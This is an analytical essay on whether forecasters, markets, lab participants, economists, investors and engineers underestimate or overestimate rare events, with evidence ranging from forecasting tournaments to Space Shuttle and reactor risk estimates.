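Tournaments can tempt forecasters to understate the chance of rare events. Suppose 20 independent events each have a 5% chance of happening, and one forecaster says 5% for all of them while a rival says 0.5%. There is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, in which case the rival gets the better Brier score. If even one happens, the rival does worse. Honest forecasts have the better expected score, but a forecaster who cares only about finishing first may prefer the gamble. The researchers say they can't be sure that anyone reasoned this way.

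They also report that, of the events to which superforecasters gave an average of less than 5% five days before the end, about 1% happened. If those forecasts averaged about 1%, they matched how often the events happened, so the result doesn't necessarily show a mistake.

Part of the dip may come from counting days backward from the resolution date. A question about whether something will happen by a deadline usually resolves early only if it happens, and forecasters can't know in advance that this is about to occur. Suppose each question runs for 100 days with a steady risk of change that adds up to 20%, and a forecaster knows this risk exactly. If nothing has happened ten days before the deadline, the correct forecast is about 2%. When change does happen, it can come at any time during the 100 days, and the correct forecast ten days earlier was about 12% on average. Across all questions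 ten days before they resolved, the average forecast is therefore about 4% while the frequency of change is about 18%, so the forecaster seems to underpredict change badly even though every forecast was correct.

The effect would be smaller in the tournament because some events, such as elections, had fixed dates. But it would still lower every group's average, at both 30 and 10 days. The ordinary forecasters therefore probably overpredicted by more than estimated, and the superforecasters' late dip is weak evidence that they leaned toward the status quo.

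### Pushing pooled forecasts toward the extremes

The Good Judgment Project also combined individual forecasts into one. A simple average tends to be too close to 50%, because forecasts near 0% have more room to err upward than downward. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that averaging untrained individuals' probabilities reduced noise but increased bias in the longer-range forecasts.

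Averaging forecasts also ignores that people may know different things. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, Tetlock imagines a president whose advisers each say there is a 70% chance that Osama bin Laden is in a certain compound. If one adviser relies on satellite images, another on informants and another on code-breaking, the president should conclude that the chance is higher than 70%.

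The project's most successful method averaged the logarithms of the forecasters' odds and then multiplied the result by a number estimated from past data. If the number is 2, odds of 1 to 9 (10%) become 1 to 81 (about 1.2%). The method also gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. Mellers and colleagues report that it beat the simple average of a control group by as much as 60%.

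When change is unlikely, this adjustment moves the forecast closer to the status quo. Its success suggests that the crowd's average usually gave unlikely changes too much probability. But a multiplier that works for ordinary tournament questions could make forecasts of very rare events worse. Multiplying the log-odds by 2 would turn 1% into 0.01%, and the tournament had far too few questions to show whether that would be an improvement.

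### The missed political shocks

People who think good forecasters lean too far toward the status quo often cite the Brexit vote of June 2016, Donald Trump's election that November, the spread of COVID-19 in early 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. How badly a forecaster missed depends on the probability they gave, when they gave it and the exact question. A 10% chance of an invasion within a year was a very different forecast in mid-2021 than on 23 February 2022, the day before the invasion began.

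The statistician Nate Silver gave Hillary Clinton a 70% chance of winning the 2016 election. Outcomes with a 30% chance happen often, and Satopää and colleagues note that nobody will ever know whether his forecast reflected bias or noise. It is also unclear which result was the status quo, because Clinton would have kept the presidency in her party, but either candidate would have been a new president.

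Even low forecasts for all four events would prove little without the rest of the forecaster's record. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 5% to each of 100 independent events. About five of them should happen, and there is a 74% chance that at least four will. A critic could list four shocks that the forecaster "missed", even though 5% was the right probability for each. Ten shocks out of the 100 would be much better evidence that the forecasts were too low, because a calibrated forecaster would see ten or more only about 3% of the time.

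Real shocks aren't independent. For example, if opinion polls understate support for populist causes in several countries, a forecaster who trusts polls will miss several results for the same reason. A cluster of misses in one year may therefore be due to faulty polls rather than a general reluctance to predict change.

### Judging forecasters only on surprises

Any forecaster who is less than certain will seem to underpredict change if a critic looks only at changes that happened. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 100 possible changes, and 20 of them happen. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the critic sees only 20 changes that happened after being given a 20% chance. Someone who gave 90% to all 100 would look far better on those 20.

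*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes this problem. After the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the press attributed superior skill to economists who had predicted it. In Italy, prosecutors put scientists on trial for failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. The scientists were convicted, then acquitted on appeal.

The researchers show the effect with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a part that forecasters can know and a part that they can't. Two forecasters have the same information. The good forecaster predicts the knowable part, which is the best anyone can do, and the "extremist" always adds 2.5 to it. Across all outcomes, the good forecaster's average error is 0.64 and the extremist's is 2.51. Among only the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist looks better, with an average error of 1.16 compared with the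 good forecaster's 1.35.

Checking forecasts only after a disaster also gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate, because someone who always predicts disaster is never penalized for false alarms. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) argues that merely sorting forecasts by outcome creates such a bias, even when the evaluator keeps all of them. Evaluators can avoid it by sorting forecasts by the probability given, for example by counting how many of the events given about a 5% chance happened.

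The same mistake can have the opposite effect. A collection of failed doomsday predictions makes forecasters seem prone to overpredict catastrophe because it leaves out the warnings that came true.

### Prices of unlikely outcomes in prediction markets

Prediction markets offer another test, with far more questions. On Kalshi, a US exchange, people trade contracts that typically pay $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 5 cents roughly corresponds to a 5% chance. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) examined over 300,000 Kalshi contracts. Prices were informative and became more accurate as closing approached, but cheap contracts won far less often than their buyers needed to break even after fees. Expensive contracts won often enough to earn small profits. Whelan, Bürgi and Deng's summary of the paper adds that contracts below 10 cents produced very large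 average losses. Economists call this pattern favourite–longshot bias, after bettors who overpay for horses that are unlikely to win.

The study groups contracts by price, so it avoids the mistake of judging forecasts only on surprises. But a correctly priced contract can still fail to break even because of fees, which take a larger share of the money spent on cheap contracts. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, the contract costs 5 cents and each side pays a 1-cent fee. The buyer pays 6 cents for something worth 5 on average and loses 17% of the money. Someone who takes the other side pays 96 cents for something worth 95 on average and loses about 1%.

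In *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, Whelan models a market whose price would equal the true probability without fees. Equal trading fees on both sides leave that price accurate, but fees on winnings generally don't. But fees can't fully explain Kalshi's prices. Buyers of expensive contracts there made money even after fees, so those contracts cost less than they were worth. Since the two sides of a bet together cost about $1, the cheap sides must have been overpriced.

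Traders also have motives besides accuracy. Some enjoy a long shot, as lottery players do. An importer who would lose money from a new tariff might sensibly pay 8 cents for a 5% chance of $1 in compensation. On Kalshi, makers post offers and takers accept them. Makers are relatively well informed, according to Whelan's 2025 version of *Makers and Takers*. On Polymarket, another exchange, the top 1% of users took 76.5% of the gains, according to work by Akey and colleagues cited in the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi’s Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars*. If a small group profits from a much larger one, some of the money behind a cheap contract probably comes from people who aren't forecasting carefully.

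Informed traders could in principle push down an inflated price on an unlikely event by betting against it, but the reward is often small. Suppose a contract costs 3 cents and pays $1 in a year if an event with a 1% chance happens. A trader who bets against it must put up 97 cents to gain 2 cents on average, a return of about 2% before fees. Unless the exchange pays interest on the stake, a savings account might do better. A price of 3% can therefore persist even if most informed traders believe the chance is 1%, especially when the contract takes longer to settle.

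In *Presentation on Prediction Markets and their Future*, Whelan calls Kalshi's prices generally pretty good forecasts and predicts that biases and fees will decline.

A cheap contract can be a bet on the status quo. If a president is far behind in the polls, the cheap contract is the one on the president staying in office, and a buyer who overpays for it is overpredicting the status quo. The market studies are therefore evidence that traders overprice many kinds of unlikely outcomes. They are weaker evidence about political upheaval, and weaker still about superforecasters, who did not stake money on each answer. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that Tetlock has said teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, which it takes to mean that their Brier scores were that much lower.

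## Laboratory evidence on rare events

Traders on Kalshi paid too much for unlikely outcomes, and people in laboratory experiments often give unlikely outcomes too much weight when they can read the odds. When people have to learn the odds by watching outcomes, they tend to give unlikely ones too little weight. Psychologists call this difference the description–experience gap. It seems to imply that people worry too little about disasters they have never lived through, although the experiments mostly measure choices rather than stated probabilities.

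Hertwig and colleagues illustrate the gap with a childhood vaccine. A parent can read that about 1 child in 14,000 has a seizure after the injection. A doctor knows the same figure but has also watched many children come to no harm. A doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has a 93% chance of never having seen a seizure, so not having seen one is weak evidence about the true rate. It may still make the doctor less worried than the parent.

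### Choosing from odds and choosing from samples

In a 2004 experiment, 100 students at the Technion in Israel chose between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their odds on a screen. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, each of which drew a random outcome from one of the gambles when pressed. These students could press the buttons as often as they liked, free of charge, before choosing a gamble to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six pairs, so 25 students in each group chose between the gambles in each pair. The table shows how many chose the first gamble in four of the pairs.

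| First gamble, or the alternative | Read the odds | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 4 points, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of 32 points, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 points, or 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |

In the first pair, the rare outcome is winning nothing. The gamble is worth 3.2 points on average, but most of the students who read the odds took the certain 3 points. Most of those who sampled took the gamble, as if the 20% chance of nothing hardly mattered. The students who sampled were also less interested in rare prizes and less afraid of a rare loss. Across all six pairs, the groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, always in the direction expected if those who sampled neglected the rare outcome.

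The students who read the odds behaved roughly as prospect theory predicts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published this theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. It replaces each probability p with a decision weight, w(p), which measures how much the outcome influences the choice. A later version, which Hau, Pleskac and colleagues (2008) set out in *The Description–Experience Gap in Risky Choice*, uses this formula for gains:

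w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 0.61 for γ, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 5.5% and a 10% chance gets about 19%. An 80% chance gets only 61%, so the theory predicts that people will prefer 3 points for certain to an 80% chance of 4.

The weight people give a rare event when making a choice can differ from how likely they think it is. Erev's *On the description-experience gap, and human reaction to dynamic systems* recounts a question on which 80% of Kahneman and Tversky's participants preferred a certain loss of 5 to a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000. Participants were told the probability, so they didn't have to estimate it, yet they gave the rare loss more weight than its probability seemed to justify. This overweighting therefore doesn't show that people would state too high a probability in a forecasting tournament.

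### How small samples hide rare outcomes

The students who sampled pressed the buttons a median of only 15 times per pair of gambles, or about seven times per gamble. If an outcome has probability p, the chance of missing it in n independent draws is (1 − p)^n. Someone who draws 15 times from one gamble has a 21% chance of never seeing a 10% outcome and an 86% chance of never seeing a 1% outcome. With seven draws, the chance of missing a 10% outcome rises to almost half.

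| Chance of the outcome | Missed in 7 draws | Missed in 15 draws | Missed in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 21% | less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 93% | 86% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 99% | 90% |

In the experiment, 18 of the 25 students who sampled the gamble with a 10% chance of 32 points never saw the prize. As far as they could tell, the gamble always gave zero points, so it made sense to take the certain 3 points. Of the 19 students who saw the prize in less than 10% of their draws, only 1 chose the gamble, compared with 4 of the other 6.

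Most small samples understate how often a rare outcome occurs, but the average across samples is correct. Suppose 1,000 people each draw 15 times from a gamble with a 1% chance of a prize. About 860 never see the prize. The other 140 see it at least once in 15 draws, a frequency of 6.7% or more. If everyone reported the frequency they had seen, the mean would be about 1% but the median would be zero.

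The median forecast could be too low if forecasters relied on separate small samples of experience, even if each reported their sample accurately. This could affect superforecasters' 0.38% median for AI extinction, but the example fits them poorly because they share most of their evidence about AI.

Hertwig and colleagues also found that later draws had more influence on students' choices. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of the choices, while those in the first half predicted 59%. Someone who relies mainly on recent draws has an even smaller sample, which is unlikely to include a rare outcome.

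### Whether sampling error explains the whole gap

Someone who never draws a prize can ignore it without having any psychological bias. Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that such unrepresentative samples account for almost the entire gap. In their reanalysis of the 2004 data, prospect theory predicted only 27% of the samplers' choices when they used the true odds. When they used the frequencies each student had seen, it predicted 69%, slightly more than the 63% for students who had read the odds.

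This is good evidence that the samples mattered, but weaker evidence that people overweight the rare outcomes they experience. One choice, for example, is between a 2.5% chance of 32 points and a 25% chance of 3. Fox and Hadar calculate that if 100 people draw eight times from each gamble, about 73 will see only zeros from the first and at least one win from the second. Almost any theory predicts that these people will choose the second gamble, so their choices count as successes for prospect theory without testing its claim about small probabilities.

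Larger samples provide a better test. Hau and colleagues repeated the experiment three times at the University of Basel. They first used small stakes, then raised them tenfold so that people would sample more, and finally required 100 draws per pair.

| Study | Median draws per pair | Samples that missed the rare outcome | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stakes | 11 | 50% | 27 points |
| Higher stakes | 33 | 25% | 13 points |
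| Required draws | 100 | 10% | 17 points |

The gap shrank when people took more draws, but didn't disappear. These averages ignore the direction of each difference, so chance alone would produce a gap of about 7 points in groups of this size. But a measure that keeps the direction gives a similar result. People who read the odds chose the option that the rare outcome favoured 59% of the time, compared with 34%, 46% and 44% in the three sampling groups. All three comparisons used the same group of 110 online participants who read the odds, so anything unusual about that group would have affected every result.

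Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, removed sampling error. They first asked 121 students in the Boston area to choose repeatedly between gambles with stated odds. They used these choices to find, for each student, a pair of gambles that the student valued about equally, such as a 10% chance of $40 and a 90% chance of a smaller amount. Some students then chose between their two gambles after reading the odds again. Others drew every ball from two virtual boxes of 100, one at a time, so they saw each outcome exactly as often as its odds implied, and they could keep a tally. The students who drew balls chose the riskier gamble 38% of the time, compared with 56% for those who read the odds.

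Barron and Ursino's second experiment has the same design and figures as Barron and Yechiam's first experiment, so it shouldn't count as a separate confirmation. Barron and Ursino also reanalysed an earlier study in which people chose between two buttons 400 times. Even participants who had seen the rare outcome about as often as expected chose as if they gave it too little weight.

The largest review is *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, by Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig. It statistically summarizes data from 28 publications, according to the accompanying *Multi-publication data set on experienced-based and description-based risky choice* (2018). In *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022) write that the review strengthens the case that the gap exists, but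 that its size ranges from very small to very large. A few studies have found a gap in the opposite direction.

Researchers from both sides of the dispute now agree that sampling error isn't the whole explanation. *Beware of black swans* (de Palma, Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2014), which Fox, Hertwig and Erev all helped write, concluded that a robust gap remains even without sampling error.

Cubitt and colleagues tested four possible causes separately: unrepresentative samples, attitudes toward unknown odds, the format of the information, and imperfect memory. Only unrepresentative samples produced a significant gap on their own. A model of how people weight probabilities suggested that some of the other causes might together produce a smaller gap.

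According to the same model, people generally overweighted rare outcomes even after learning about them through sampling. A study can therefore find that experience lowers the weight of a rare event without showing that the weight is too low. Suppose a 10% outcome gets a weight of 19% when people read the odds and 13% when they sample. The weight is lower after sampling but still above 10%. Barron and Ursino's result may be of this kind, because they chose each person's gambles based on earlier choices from stated odds.

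Erev suggests that people may rely on small samples because they look for past situations that resemble the present one. In his example, a button pays −1 three times and then +2, repeats this sequence twice more, and then pays −1 three more times. Most people would press it next, expecting +2, even though the button has lost an average of 0.4 points a round. They are relying on only the three earlier rounds that followed three losses in a row. This is sensible if the outcomes follow a pattern, but if they are random, it ignores most of the evidence.

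### When people state a probability

When researchers ask for probabilities directly, people often overestimate rare events. Barron and Yechiam describe a 1978 study by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues in which people judged how often various causes of death occurred and consistently overestimated the rarest ones. In later research, teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6% on average, when it was about 0.04%. Americans thought a smoker had a 38% chance of developing lung cancer, but the true figure was between 6% and 13%.

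A common explanation is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how frequent something is by how easily examples come to mind. Unusual deaths are memorable, so they seem more common than they are. *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making* proposes a related model in which people evaluate a decision by imagining its possible outcomes, and extreme outcomes come to mind more often than their probability warrants.

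Memorable examples can't be the only reason people overestimate small chances. In a 1993 experiment that Barron and Yechiam describe, people estimated the chance that an icon would get past a sliding door on a computer screen. They overestimated small chances of both success and failure, though neither outcome was frightening or likely to be in the news.

Random error could also produce this pattern, because it tends to raise the average estimate of an unlikely event. Suppose the true chance is 1%, and each person's error is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by five. Half the group will say about 4.8% and half about 0.2%, for an average of 2.5%.

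Random error affects the median less than the mean. If errors of every size are equally likely to raise or lower the odds, the median stays at 1% in a large group, so random error can make a mean too high without making a median such as 0.38% too high. A minority can also distort a mean. If 37% of the teenagers had answered 50% because they had no idea, and the rest had answered zero, the mean would have been 18.5% and the median zero. The same problem could affect surveys about market crashes or AI.

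The students in Barron and Yechiam's first experiment overestimated the chance of a loss but usually chose the option that exposed them to it. They may have overestimated it because losses are especially memorable, so a later experiment made the rare outcome a gain. Twenty students chose repeatedly between a certain 2.7 points and a 15% chance of 18. On average, they estimated that chance at 21%, which would have made the gamble worth about 3.8 points, but they took the certain 2.7 points 77% of the time. All 20 students overestimated the chance of the prize but chose as if it were below 15%.

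Szollosi and colleagues' explanation that people expected the outcomes to follow a pattern can account for the figures in the first experiment. In that experiment, the risky button was the better choice whenever the chance of losing 20 points was below 15%. Suppose a student thought the chance of a loss was 10% on 80% of the rounds and 95% on the rest, when a loss seemed due. The student's average estimate would be 27%, and the student would press the risky button 80% of the time. Barron and Yechiam found these same averages, but each of this student's choices follows from what the student believed on that round.

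Evidence from Szollosi and colleagues supports this account. About three-quarters of their participants gave estimates that changed with the time since the last rare outcome, as if they were looking for a pattern. For 83%, higher estimates of the loss went with fewer risky choices.

The overestimation shrank when the researchers paid people for accurate estimates, and it shrank further when people only had to estimate, not choose. Although participants overestimated the chance of a rare outcome on the next round, they later recalled seeing about 15 rare outcomes on average, when they had seen 18.

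### Catastrophes that people have only read about

A catastrophe that nobody has experienced but many people have read about in detail fits neither laboratory condition exactly. In one respect it resembles sampling, because each year without a disaster is like a draw without the rare outcome. If the annual risk is 0.1%, there is a 95% chance that 50 years will pass without the event. In the laboratory, a few people would see the rare outcome, and its average frequency across everyone's samples would be close to the true probability. Nobody can experience human extinction and report it afterwards, so its average observed frequency is zero whatever the risk.

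Hadar and Fox (2009), in *Information asymmetry in decision from description versus decision from experience*, argue that the gap comes largely from differences in what people know about which events are possible and which are certain. A student who drew only zeros had no way of knowing that the button could pay 32 points. But someone who has read about AI systems escaping human control knows that it could happen, so this kind of ignorance would not explain why they overlooked it.

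People may neglect a risk even after reading about it. Erev describes an experiment in which people read the odds and then chose between a certain loss of 1 and a 5% chance of losing 20. Before they saw any outcomes, 49% took the gamble. After five rounds of seeing the outcomes, 65% did. A long run of uneventful years could likewise make people less cautious about a danger they have read about.

Detailed warnings also differ from the descriptions in these experiments, which include the odds. A story about an AI catastrophe may make the outcome easy to imagine without giving any reliable odds, so prospect theory's decision weights don't apply directly. A closer comparison is Tetlock's exercise on the break-up of Canada, in which thinking through separate scenarios led experts to give probabilities that added up to more than 1.

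A domain expert who has read many AI scenarios may resemble the parent reading about the vaccine, and a superforecaster who has seen many predicted disasters fail to happen may resemble the doctor. We can use a published frequency to judge who is too worried about the vaccine, but no such figure exists for AI catastrophe.

The finding that people underweight events they haven't experienced is about their choices, so it doesn't by itself show that a stated forecast such as 0.38% is too low.

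The studies of stated probabilities also provide little evidence on whether people overestimate the probability of an event that they know is possible but have never seen. Barron and Yechiam's participants had seen the rare outcome many times, as it came up in about 15% of rounds. Hau and colleagues also found that people slightly overestimated small probabilities, but they analysed estimates only for gambles from which a person had seen more than one outcome, which excluded everyone who had never seen the rare one.

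## Recessions, market crashes and technical disasters

Recessions, stock market crashes and accidents in complex machines have happened often enough for researchers to compare earlier estimates with actual outcomes. Economists, investors and engineers were judging real dangers when they made these estimates, so their errors are more relevant to forecasts of AI catastrophe than errors in button-pressing experiments. Economists and investors tended to overestimate the chances, while Space Shuttle managers greatly underestimated them.

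### Recessions missing from growth forecasts

In *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, An, Jalles and Loungani (2018) compared growth forecasts with outcomes in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. They used the consensus forecast, which is the average of private-sector economists' forecasts, and defined a recession as any year in which a country's output fell. Recessions occurred in 153 of 1,306 country-years, a base rate of 12%.

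| Date of the forecast | Recessions forecast, out of 153 | False alarms, out of 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the same year | 84 | 27 |
| October of the same year | 118 | 33 |

The International Monetary Fund's forecasts were almost identical, with 6 of the 153 recessions forecast in April of the year before.

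A growth forecast is a single number, so an economist can miss every recession despite having the probability right. Missed recessions alone therefore don't show that economists underestimate the risk. Suppose an economist forecasts 3% growth every year, and actual growth varies around that forecast in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.55 percentage points. The chance of growth below zero is Φ(−3/2.55), or about 12%. If recessions happen in 12% of years, this economist knows the correct risk and still never forecasts a recession. The forecast would drop below zero only if a recession became more likely than not, and a year ahead there may rarely be enough evidence for that.

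The size of the errors doesn't settle the question either. In recession years, growth forecasts from the previous April were too high by 5.85 percentage points on average, but any sensible forecast will look too high if we check only the worst years. An and colleagues found that in booms, forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low in December of the boom year. This looks more like a habit of staying close to normal growth than like optimism.

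Revisions are better evidence of a mistake, because economists who use all their information shouldn't revise their forecasts in a predictable direction. When the consensus moved by 1 point between October and April, it moved on average another 0.35 points in the same direction by the following October. So economists generally adjusted too slowly, although An and colleagues couldn't detect this in recession years. Average forecasts for all years also drifted downward, which suggests the early ones were somewhat too optimistic. The global financial crisis probably contributed to this drift, since 40 of the 153 recessions were in 2009.

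An and colleagues suggest that economists may lack information, be reluctant to accept bad news, or fear that a false alarm would hurt their reputation more than a correct warning would help it. If reputation is the reason, their published growth forecasts might not reflect what they believe.

### Economists' probabilities of falling output

The Survey of Professional Forecasters has asked US economists since 1968 for the probability that gross domestic product (GDP) will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Lahiri and Wang (2006), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, checked the average answers up to 2004, a period in which GDP fell in 20 of about 140 quarters.

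| Quarters ahead | Average probability | How often GDP fell | Average before falls | Average before other quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.7% | 14.0% | 55.7% | 13.8% |
| 1 | 19.7% | 14.1% | 38.8% | 16.6% |
| 2 | 18.7% | 14.2% | 26.2% | 17.4% |
| 3 | 17.8% | 14.3% | 19.8% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 18.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 18.1% |

The economists overestimated the probability of falling GDP at every horizon, by 3.5 to 5.7 percentage points. Yet four quarters ahead, their average probability never went above 40%. If only probabilities above 50% count as warnings, they missed every fall at that horizon, even though they overestimated the risk by 4 percentage points on average.

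The overprediction is uncertain. The 20 quarters come from only six episodes, and six more quarters of falling GDP would have removed most of the gap. Lahiri and Wang found no statistically significant miscalibration at any horizon. But *The Calibration of Probabilistic Economic Forecasts*, which uses a method that doesn't sort forecasts into groups, reports strong evidence of miscalibration in professional recession forecasts.

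A clearer problem is that the economists couldn't tell a year ahead which quarters GDP would fall in. The average probability they gave for a fall was 18.1%, whether or not one followed. To predict 90% of the falls a year ahead, someone using the survey would also have had to warn of a fall in 91% of the quarters that didn't have one.

Rudebusch and Williams (2007), in *Forecasting Recessions*, show that a simple model predicted falls in GDP significantly more accurately than economists did three and four quarters ahead. The model used only the gap between interest rates on ten-year and three-month US government debt, which was also available to the economists. They could therefore have given higher probabilities before many of the falls and lower ones at other times. Their average probability was probably too high, but they still gave too little probability to the falls that a better forecaster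 would have anticipated.

Rudebusch and Williams also calculated the probability of falling GDP implied by the economists' growth forecasts and the usual size of their errors. It was generally close to the probability the economists stated. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the median forecasts are likewise for growth, at 2.1% to 2.3% over the next four quarters, but the average probability of a fall in GDP is 20% to 22% in each quarter.

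In February 2001, economists gave a 32% chance that GDP would fall in the next quarter, according to the Philadelphia Fed's *The Anxious Index*. A recession began in March. The forecast was a miss if counted as yes-or-no, but 32% was more than twice the base rate.

### Investors' estimates of a crash

The economist Robert Shiller has surveyed wealthy individuals and institutional investors since 1989. He asks them for the probability of a catastrophic US stock market crash in the next six months, like those of 28 October 1929 and 19 October 1987. The market fell by 12.8% on the first of those days and 22.6% on the second.

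In *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2024) analysed 16,214 survey responses and found that respondents put the chance of a stock market crash in the next six months at 19.3% on average. The chance in any six months was 1.7% based on the number of such crashes between 1929 and 1988, and about 1% over the whole history of the Dow Jones index.

Two crashes are too few to give a precise base rate, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. If the chance had been 19% in every half-year, about 12 of the 64 half-years from 1989 to 2020 should have contained a crash. Only one did, when the Dow fell 12.9% on 16 March 2020, barely enough to count as a crash.

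*Crash Beliefs from Investor Surveys* (Kim, 2016) reports that investors' median estimate of the probability of a crash was 10% for 1989 to 2015. That is still about six times the historical figure, so a few very frightened investors or random error can't explain the gap.

Some investors may have been thinking of a slower fall than a one-day crash. Goetzmann and colleagues used the prices of stock options, which investors buy partly as insurance, to estimate the chance of a fall of at least 15% over six months. These estimates averaged 6.2%, close to how often such falls have happened since 1926. Even if investors had this slower fall in mind, their average answer was about three times too high.

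The question's alarming wording doesn't seem to explain the high estimates. Goetzmann and colleagues gave 500 people on an online work platform different versions of the question. One version left out "catastrophic" and changed "crash" to "decline", and another replaced the two dates with a fall of 20%. The answers barely changed, though Shiller's investors, who weren't part of this test, might have reacted differently. The investors who gave high probabilities were also more inclined to sell, which suggests they meant their answers. An earlier version of the research, *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2016), found that higher crash estimates went with weaker flows of money into mutual funds.

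According to Kim, recent negative press coverage was associated with higher estimates of the probability of a crash after the market had fallen, while positive coverage made no difference. The higher estimates may be rational, since bad financial news can contain information about the risk of a crash.

Earthquakes provide a cleaner test because a moderate earthquake gives an investor almost no information about the stock market. Goetzmann and colleagues found that respondents who had been within 30 miles of an earthquake in the previous 30 days gave higher crash probabilities. They interpret this as fear of one danger affecting judgments about another. They compare it with a 1983 experiment by Johnson and Tversky, in which reading about one kind of tragedy made people think unrelated dangers were more likely.

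But news and fear probably explain the changes in the estimates better than their overall level. The investors' average stayed above the option-based estimate even when markets were calm and after prices had risen.

Investors put the chance of a crash at 19% on average, almost the same as the economists' 18% for a fall in GDP, although falls in GDP were about eight times as common as crashes. People who want to convey that a danger is serious but unlikely may choose a number near 20% without thinking much about how often it happens. If so, they will overpredict the rarest dangers most. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

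### The Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In his appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on a flight at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if management was right, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

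NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia, a rate of 1 in 68 flights. The chance of at least two losses was 39% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and about one in a million under management's estimate of 1 in 100,000.

This comparison is slightly unfair to management, because Feynman would not have investigated the estimates if Challenger had landed safely. Hindsight may also have raised the engineers' figures. The 110 flights after Challenger, of which NASA lost one, are a better test. The chance of at least one loss in those flights was 67% at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, and about 0.1% at management's estimate of 1 in 100,000. These calculations ignore the safety improvements NASA made after the accident.

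Management couldn't have inferred such a low risk from the Shuttle's own record. The Shuttle had flown successfully 24 times before the Challenger disaster, but a vehicle with a 1 in 100 chance of failure per flight has a 79% chance of flying 24 times without a loss. NASA had neither the vast number of flights nor the very trustworthy calculation that could have supported a figure of 1 in 100,000.

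Both groups were responsible for the Shuttle, so responsibility alone doesn't explain the low estimate. Managers had to defend a launch schedule and budget, and they worked further from the hardware. Either difference could have made them more confident, but we can't tell from the two estimates which one mattered.

### Reactor core damage

Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of an accident by listing events that could start one, such as a broken pipe, and tracing what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They multiply the probabilities along each path to get the chance of that path, then add up the chances of all the paths that end with the reactor core melting. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used this method and put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

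By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. Large amounts of fuel had melted in five reactors in three major accidents: one reactor at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one major accident per 4,800 reactor-years, or one badly damaged reactor per 2,900. These figures leave out smaller partial melts, such as those at Fermi 1 in the United States in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980. At the study's rate, the expected number of major accidents was 0.7, with about a 4% chance of three or more.

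However, the study examined American plants, and Chernobyl had a very different design. US reactors of the type in the study, which are cooled by ordinary water, have had one core melt in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If the chance of a melt is 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one in 4,000 reactor-years is 18%, so the American record alone doesn't show that the estimate was too low.

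These calculations probably come out low, because they include only the paths someone thought of, and a missing path can only add to the risk. If a team finds ten paths with a chance of 1 in 100,000 each, the total is 1 in 10,000. If it overlooks one path with a chance of 1 in 1,000, the true total is eleven times as high.

Shared causes can make an even larger difference. If a reactor has two backup pumps that each fail one time in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both pumps fail together one time in a million. But if 5% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a flood or a maintenance error, they fail together about 1 time in 20,000. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the risk by a factor of about 50. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators, so one natural disaster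 disabled several safeguards at several reactors.

Defenders of the method reply that analysts often offset omissions with pessimistic assumptions, such as ignoring repairs that operators would probably complete in time. Later analyses include fires, floods, human error and known shared causes of failure, and operators have improved their plants after each accident. The old accident record may therefore overstate the current risk.

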